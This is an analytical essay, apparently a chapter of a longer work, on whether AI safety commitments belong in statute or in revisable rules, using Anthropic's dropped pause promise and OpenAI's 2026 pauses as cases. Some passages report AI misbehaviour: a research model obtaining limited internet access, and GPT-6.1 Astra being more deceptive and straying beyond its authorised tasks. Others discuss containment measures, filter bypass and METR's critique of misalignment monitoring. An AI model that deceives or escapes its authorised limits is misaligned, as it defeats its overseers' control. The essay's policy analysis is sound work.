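Companies have a strong reason to lobby an agency that can change a rule. They can afford specialists who attend every consultation, while the people a rule protects rarely know it is under review. The agency's staff may also hope to work for the companies later. A statute seems safer, because a company that loses the vote usually has to wait years for another chance to change it.

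The ozone limit gives this objection some support. In 2008 the EPA chose 0.075 parts per million, although its scientific advisers had unanimously recommended 0.060 to 0.070. The agency then planned a stricter limit, but in 2011 President Barack Obama told it to withdraw the plan, citing the burden of regulation during an economic recovery. The Supreme Court had ruled that the EPA may not consider cost when setting the limit, but cost apparently still affected when the agency could tighten it.

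But companies lobby legislatures too. Ha (2025) reports in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* that Hochul proposed scaling back the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. The later amendment cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. In California, amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. An earlier draft also required yearly audits starting in 2030, a date that a California State Assembly committee had pushed back to give auditing firms time to grow. The final law requires no audits. Lawmakers may have made these changes because they found the original terms excessive, but the changes show that writing a rule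 into a bill doesn't protect it from pressure.

The EU's 2026 amendment also loosened the AI Act in some respects. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems by 12 or 16 months, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. It replaced a duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a duty to support their learning, partly in response to complaints about the burden. Outsiders can check whether the standards were late more easily than they can assess those complaints.

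The objection is therefore strongest when an agency has no instructions about which changes it may make and why. Lawmakers can limit the direction of those changes, as some AI laws already do. The 2026 amendment lets the Commission suspend AI Act requirements for certain products only if other safety laws protect people equally well. New York's office may accept incident reports made under federal rules in place of its own only if those rules are at least substantially equivalent.

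A legislature could apply the same principle to the computing threshold. It could let an agency extend the law to more models immediately, but exempt models only after independent advisers have published evidence that those models are not dangerous. Each exemption could lapse after two years unless the agency renewed it. The statute itself would set the risk limit, the baseline and the duty to withhold a model that exceeds the limit, because evidence about computing power gives no reason to change them. American lawmakers would have to grant these powers explicitly, since in 2024 federal courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, and state courts may be no more deferential.

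Companies could still persuade the agency to do nothing while a threshold became too lax. The Clean Air Act addresses this by letting citizens sue the EPA when it misses a deadline, which is how health groups obtained the 1993 ozone decision. The RAISE Act creates no private right to sue over violations, and SB 53 leaves penalties to California's attorney general. If lawmakers give an AI agency the power to revise a threshold, they should also set a deadline for each review and let someone outside government sue if the agency misses it.

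## Two cases: Anthropic's dropped pause commitment and OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic became the first AI developer to publish a safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In it, the company promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build stronger models outpaced its ability to follow the corresponding safety procedures. It removed that promise in February 2026. OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, paused more in September, and shelved a model it had meant to release in October. The questions in each case are which belief about the world had changed, who judged the evidence, and whether any earlier promise required the decision.

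### From the first version to version 3.0

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Level 3 was for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, and level 4 was for something more dangerous that the company expected to define later. The 2023 text allowed one exception based on other developers' conduct. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, explains that the company might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The company's example was a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help with the defence.

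In October 2024 the company greatly widened the exception. Anthropic might now lower its own safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world, because Anthropic's model would then add little risk. It would have to acknowledge the overall danger and make a significant effort to persuade the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund note that this clause was in a footnote and that it made all of the company's commitments conditional in principle.

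In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before it built models at the level below. In May 2025 it decided that its level 3 security no longer had to stop theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained in its changelog that the attacks it feared needed many people to have unguarded access to a model, which they were more likely to get by tricking the model than by stealing it. Holden Karnofsky, who had joined the company that January to work on the policy, later wrote that protection against skilled employees with authorised access would have been unrealistic in the time available. Both explanations may be true, but only the one in the changelog implies that the safeguard was unnecessary. Anthropic narrowed the standard in the same month that it switched on its level 3 safeguards and had to meet it.

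The promise itself remained in the policy through these changes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still began by describing a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risks acceptable. Anthropic removed that wording in version 3.0.

### What replaced the promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry ought to do. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic will keep safeguards at least as strong as those of level 3. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that not even a leading state could misuse or steal the model. Its own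 plans at that threshold are more modest and include research projects on security, detailed logs of its internal work, and systematic tests of how its models behave.

Anthropic publishes dated goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. One goal was to build an automated system that looks for ways around the filters on its own models and finds at least as much as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to do the same. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company finished this in October 2026, almost three months early, though it graded the result itself. Anthropic may change its goals, but says it will strive not to weaken one simply because it could not reach it. This separates failing to reach a goal from no longer valuing it, which Nussbaum and Sen described as the difference between object failure and value rejection. Anthropic is right to make this distinction, but because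 it promises only to "strive", it decides for itself which of the two explains a change.

The company also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must state how much risk remains after its safeguards and why the benefits justify it. If it believes the risk from the whole industry is high, and goes ahead partly because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it must describe what it knows about those rivals and what it has done to warn the public. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Outside reviewers must see a nearly complete copy if a model can automate AI research and the public copy omits something essential. Since April 2026, the Trust can also request a review at other times. In July, the company restricted internal access to the full report from all staff with regular clearance to a group of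 at least 200 employees.

Duties to delay a model remain only in Appendix A, which deals with competitors. These duties apply to "highly capable" models, which for now means those that pass the threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | Under the 2024 and 2025 versions | Under version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model. | It waits until its safeguards are adequate. | It waits until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is gone. |
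| It has strong evidence that all rivals with such models have contained the risk. | It waits until its safeguards are adequate. | It waits until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. |
| A close rival is careless. | It waits, unless it uses the exception and presses the government to regulate. | It has no duty to wait. |
| It cannot tell how careful its rivals are. | It waits. | It has no duty to wait. |

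The last two rows describe the situations Anthropic is most likely to face. Suppose it has four rivals and is 90% sure that each has good safeguards. If those judgments are independent, it is only about 66% sure that all four do (0.9⁴), which is not strong evidence. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not have similar ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and raises them if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead.

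In April 2026 the company added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. It had always been free to pause, and the sentence gives no criteria for deciding when to do so.

### Three reasons and the premise behind them

One of Anthropic's three reasons for the rewrite was that its capability thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models clearly approached some of them, but Anthropic could not tell from its tests whether they had crossed. This doubt is no evidence that the models are less dangerous, and a company can deal with it by treating the model as above the threshold, as Anthropic did when it adopted the level 3 measures. The belief that failed was about how others would respond. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the ambiguity undermined that hope because a company that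 is unsure of its own results makes a weak case to anybody else.

Another reason, also a belief about other people's conduct, was that governments had acted slowly and American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

Anthropic's remaining reason was that it might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. It cited RAND, an American research organisation, which had written that security able to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". This is a good reason to stop promising such security by a certain date, but it does not show that the company should go ahead without it, because Anthropic can always refrain from training a model it cannot secure. To conclude that it should not wait, Anthropic needs the further premise that waiting would do more harm than going ahead.

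Anthropic states that premise in the introduction to version 3.0. It argues that if one developer paused while others pressed on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. All three reasons therefore depend on what rivals would do. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thinks it is likely enough to prepare for. The company revised its promise because of a forecast about competitors, and none of its reasons was that the danger had turned out smaller than it believed in 2023.

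### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, gives a different main reason for the revision. He writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that it was meant above all to correct design flaws. He says he had always regarded the original as a first attempt and would have argued for a much less ambitious one if he had expected people to treat it as sacred. He also points out that the text always allowed revision.

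He thinks the old policy worked well at level 3. To make the company's filters hard to bypass, engineers had to build them into its products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to handle complaints from blocked customers, rule on requests for exemptions, and make sure that partner companies ran the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities, and the written commitment made it difficult for any of them to neglect the work. How much this improved safety is disputed. Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, replied under the post that about ten hours of effort still defeats the protections on basically any model, though he added that he had spent only about five hours thinking about the question.

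Level 4 went badly. People generally understood it to require protection against state-backed hackers, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this in the time available except by pausing, perhaps for years. Staff could gamble on long shots, or improve security gradually and hope the requirement wouldn't apply soon. Anyone who concluded that a model had crossed the threshold would have triggered a pause that Karnofsky thought would badly damage the company and do little good. He reports "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't believe his colleagues made unreasonable judgments about them.

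Karnofsky's account is valuable evidence because he watched the assessments being made. The illustrative model of fixed and revisable rules included a term for this distortion, and his account suggests that the term was not small. But it doesn't settle what to do about the distortion. Anthropic could have handed the decision about the threshold to outside testers and kept the consequence of crossing it.

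The lost urgency that Karnofsky describes at level 4 also has a second possible explanation. Kydland and Prescott's argument implies that people won't prepare for a rule if they expect those in charge to abandon it. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic should pause for years, and he writes that no leading AI company will slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. If many of his colleagues thought the same, the level 4 commitment may have failed to motivate them partly because they did not expect Anthropic to keep it.

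He expects the Roadmap's goals to work better, just as a runner may run faster by chasing a personal best than by chasing the world record. He thinks the company has a strong incentive to meet the goals, because missing one would embarrass it and count against the people responsible. He accepts that this incentive is weaker than the threat of having to stop training new models, and that nobody yet knows whether the Roadmap as a whole will be as powerful as the old commitments.

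### The case against the change

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects that people relied on Anthropic's promise to pause and that the company gained from letting them. He does not argue that Anthropic should have paused simply because it had said it would. He thanks the company for announcing the change in policy before it needed it, and says that almost no critic wants it to honour a pause that makes no sense.

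He has good evidence that they were encouraged to. In 2023 a critic wrote that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy. Habryka says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to change course, and that some said they were ready to pause if the company could not keep out state-backed hackers. Even then, he thought the company would change that requirement before it had to meet it. Hubinger has since replied that he was describing what the conditions were and never said they wouldn't change.

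Anthropic's side concedes much of this. Karnofsky accepts that the company is responsible for the impression it gave. Drake Thomas, an employee who considers version 3.0 an improvement, wrote that many staff, himself included, had made the commitments sound more ironclad in 2023 and 2024 than they were, and that this "reflected pretty poor judgement and merits criticism".

If a company merely believes that it ought to pause, it can change its mind when it learns new facts, and nobody else has a claim against it. Once it has promised to pause, other people may have relied on that promise by taking jobs with the company, defending it, or no longer asking for a law. The company then owes them something even if it has good reasons to change its mind, at the least an admission that it let them rely on the promise. Habryka thinks Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy because it was unworkable,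 and that people should still hold the company to account for having made the promise.

Mowshowitz and Karnofsky disagree most sharply about whether that reaction is useful. Karnofsky would like people to judge each change only on its merits, with no presumption against loosening. Mowshowitz answers that the anger was the enforcement mechanism. Lohmann's theory of audience costs supports him, since nothing else penalized breaking a voluntary promise. Karnofsky's proposal would be fairer if outsiders could judge the merits, but they usually see neither the tests nor the discussions behind a revision, and developers describe their weakenings vaguely. Some presumption against a looser text is therefore reasonable until the company has shown its evidence. Karnofsky does point out that this revision took him a year of effort, so the company was hardly changing its promises at will.

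### Was the promise basic?

Many critics took the sentence "do not proceed without adequate safeguards" to mean that Anthropic would hold back whatever others did. But Karnofsky says that the company always had language warning that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones.

To apply Sen's test, suppose that rivals go ahead without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's 2023 text suggests it thought it should still hold back, except in an emergency on the scale of an imminent global catastrophe. By October 2024, its position was that it might not have to if a rival reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. In 2026, its position was that it should hold back only if it had a clear lead or strong evidence that all its rivals were careful.

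On this evidence the promise was never basic, because even its first version listed a fact that would overturn it. Critics who remember an unconditional vow are remembering what employees told them, not what the company had written. But Karnofsky's "always" is also too strong. Over two and a half years, Anthropic went from an exception it would probably never use, for a bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe, to an exception for competitors with weaker safeguards, which are a normal part of business.

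The answer also varies from person to person, as Sen's definition would suggest. Karnofsky helped to develop the idea of these policies with METR in 2023, and METR's first post about them already said that a developer might continue if careless rivals were pressing ahead. His judgment depended from the beginning on what others did. An engineer who joined Anthropic because she thought that nobody may gamble with strangers' lives, whatever others do, would have held a different judgment, even if she expressed it in the same words. No evidence about competitors could give her a reason to accept version 3.0. Mowshowitz quotes an observer who noticed that opponents of the change tend to talk about duties, while its defenders tend to talk about consequences. Anthropic could have prevented much of this dispute by stating prominently, beside its promise in 2023, what it would do if rivals pressed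 ahead.

### Can rivals' conduct justify loosening?

For somebody who thinks in terms of duties, a careless rival may not be a reason to go ahead. Somebody who wants to minimize total risk must believe three things before treating it as one: that the rival would continue whatever Anthropic did, that a pause would not persuade governments to step in, and that Anthropic's presence among the leading developers removes more risk than its own models add.

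Karnofsky defends the first two. He thinks some companies close behind would see a pause as an opportunity, and that Anthropic would look deluded without convincing evidence of danger. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal and might have prompted action. Nobody had tried a pause when they wrote, so both views are guesses, although Karnofsky's draws on more direct experience of policymakers.

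An invented example shows what the third belief requires. Suppose that rivals' models would carry a 5% chance of catastrophe if Anthropic stopped, and that its own models would add one percentage point if it continued. Continuing would then lower the total risk only if Anthropic's influence cut the rivals' risk by more than 20%. If its own models would add only 0.1 percentage points, a cut of more than 2% would be enough. Anthropic has to estimate both how safe its models are and how much its influence reduces rivals' risk, and it has a stake in both estimates.

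There is some evidence of such influence. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports that when new recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, so he is not a neutral witness, but the mechanism is plausible. Such influence can also lower standards. Williams and Freund worry that other developers will cite version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own promises without copying its reports.

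Rivals' conduct can therefore be a legitimate reason to loosen a commitment, but the company that benefits should not be the only one to decide whether that reason applies. This is an argument for an escape clause that requires an outsider's consent. Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic had to use its exception, but decided that using it would alarm nobody, because the evidence of danger would still be unclear, and would only teach other developers that such commitments vanish when they become inconvenient. He may well be right that nobody would be alarmed, but a clause requiring consent would still make the company state its reason and let an outsider refuse, however the public reacted.

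Williams and Freund raise a different problem, which is that with the exception in place, Anthropic would have been tempted to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. The same temptation exists under version 3.0, where the company can make that argument in a Risk Report. The best safeguard in the present text is the requirement that the Trust approve such a report, but it applies only if Anthropic itself concludes that the industry-wide risk is high.

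The two GovAI researchers began with a rather negative view of the change and ended with a more positive one. They would rather Anthropic be honest about its constraints than have a commitment it won't follow, and they value the Risk Reports, especially because these cover models Anthropic uses only internally. They also think Anthropic could have promised more, such as a minimum number of staff for its Roadmap goals, or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. Neither promise depends on what rivals do, and the company gave no reason against them.

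### What happened after February

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automating AI research. Karnofsky had written in February that, under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed the corresponding line would have required the company to pause or slow down unilaterally. Anthropic therefore withdrew the promise about nine months before it would probably have taken effect. Karnofsky had been pressing for the change since February 2025, so the timing doesn't prove that the company acted to avoid a pause. But he also wrote that the leadership saw a reasonable probability of crossing such lines within two years, so the company knew that the promise might take effect.

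The new reporting has had one real test. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic made eight claims to support its view that misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, posed little risk of catastrophe. METR assessed this argument in its October *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the company's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

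That review is a point in favour of version 3.0, because an outsider with access found and reported a weakness that the public could not have seen. It also identifies the premise behind the reassurance, which is that the risk is low because the models are limited. If so, the risk will rise as the models improve. The old policy attached a consequence to that rise, whereas a Risk Report provides only an explanation.

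On 18 November the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because the company warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the dropped pause commitment, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. More than 1,000 people signed the statement within a week. They ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they are very unlikely to have agreed on what Anthropic should have done. The number of signatures is better evidence that Anthropic had lost trust than that it was wrong to revise its commitment.

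Amodei's essay appeared at the end of that month. He argued that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build AI first, but that developers must slow down enough to develop it safely. He believes that safe AI is possible, but added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". In Sen's terms, he has declared his judgment nonbasic and named the belief that supports it, which most executives don't do. He did not say in the essay what evidence would change that belief, or who apart from Anthropic would assess that evidence.

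Anthropic announced a pause alongside the essay. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the company wanted time to strengthen its protections against unauthorised hacking, and that Amodei might extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the pause covers general release. Amodei described the company's steps as voluntary and unilateral, so he did not present them as required by the Responsible Scaling Policy.

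This supports Karnofsky's claim that a company without a binding promise may still hold back. Mowshowitz promised in April to admit he was wrong about Anthropic if it ever paused for an extended period at an important cost to itself. Six weeks is not long, and Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose on the news. An extension in January would be a harder test. The pause's weakness as a safeguard is that no one else can apply "satisfied" as a standard. If Amodei had said he would release the model only once expert testers' success rate in getting help with an attack fell to a stated level, outsiders could tell in January whether he was keeping his word. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development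 that month. It could include such a figure.

### OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model

OpenAI never withdrew a promise as prominent as Anthropic's, and it held back three times in the second half of 2026.

| Decision | What prompted it | Relation to an earlier commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause in some training, announced on 18 August | Concern about models with advanced hacking abilities | Close to what the framework required |
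| Pause in training and testing the most capable models, 20 September to 1 October | A research model gained limited access to the internet | Apparently a judgment made at the time |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, reported on 28 September | Poor results in tests of the model's behaviour | Followed company standards, which outsiders could not check |

The August pause, which Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...*, affected reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI paused about two weeks before it concluded that Astra had reached the highest threshold for hacking in its framework. The April 2025 version of the framework requires safeguards for a model at that threshold during development as well as at release, so a pause in training is the sort of step the commitment was meant to produce. But because OpenAI acted before reaching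 that conclusion, the framework may have prepared it to pause without strictly requiring it to.

OpenAI's September pause was a response to an event that no capability threshold describes. The company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that it had stopped training and evaluating its strongest models after a research model obtained limited internet access. It introduced new rules after stopping this work. Its most advanced training now runs without a live internet connection, its strongest models continually test the barriers around them, and a central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must make an evidence-based argument that a model is safe, and reviewers must approve each step from research to employee use to public release.

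The order of events supports part of Karnofsky's argument. OpenAI could hardly have written good versions of those rules before it knew how its containment would fail, and a rigid list from 2023 would probably have covered something else. The order of events also supports making rules fixed once a company has learned what they should be. Anyone with access can check whether a shutdown takes 35 seconds. But describing a practice doesn't commit a company to keeping it, and OpenAI could give these measures more force by putting them in its framework under a rule that makes them hard to loosen.

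The shelved release is the most expensive of the three decisions and the hardest to classify. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model does what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. If OpenAI wrote those standards before it saw the results, it kept a commitment at some cost. If it decided afterwards that the results were not good enough, it exercised good judgment, which is welcome but gives the public less reason to expect the same next time. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Readers would need both models' results on the same tests to know whether it met the standards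 that GPT-6.1 Astra missed.

These episodes also bear on the dispute about unilateral pauses. OpenAI paused for two weeks, then for less than two, and lost a planned release, but it still had one of the strongest public models in November. A leading developer can evidently survive a short pause. But Karnofsky's argument was about a pause that might last for years, and nothing either company did in 2026 tests that argument.

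### OpenAI's own clause on rivals

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework also allows the company to lower its requirements for a type of capability if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than that developer's. These conditions may have changed since OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026.

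The clause is better than Anthropic's 2024 exception in one respect, because it requires OpenAI to remain more protective than its rival. But this minimum depends on how good the rival's safeguards are. If a careless company's safeguards stop 40% of dangerous requests and OpenAI's stop 95%, OpenAI could cut its own to 50% and remain more protective. If another company then matched the 40%, the comparison would not require either of them to improve. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI could argue that a little more danger makes no difference in a world that is already dangerous.

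OpenAI also judges every condition itself. It decides whether the rival's release has really changed the risk, whether its own change adds to that risk, and whose safeguards are better, although it knows little about how other companies' safeguards perform. An outside evaluator who works inside several companies could check the comparison, and would have no product of its own whose release depended on the result.
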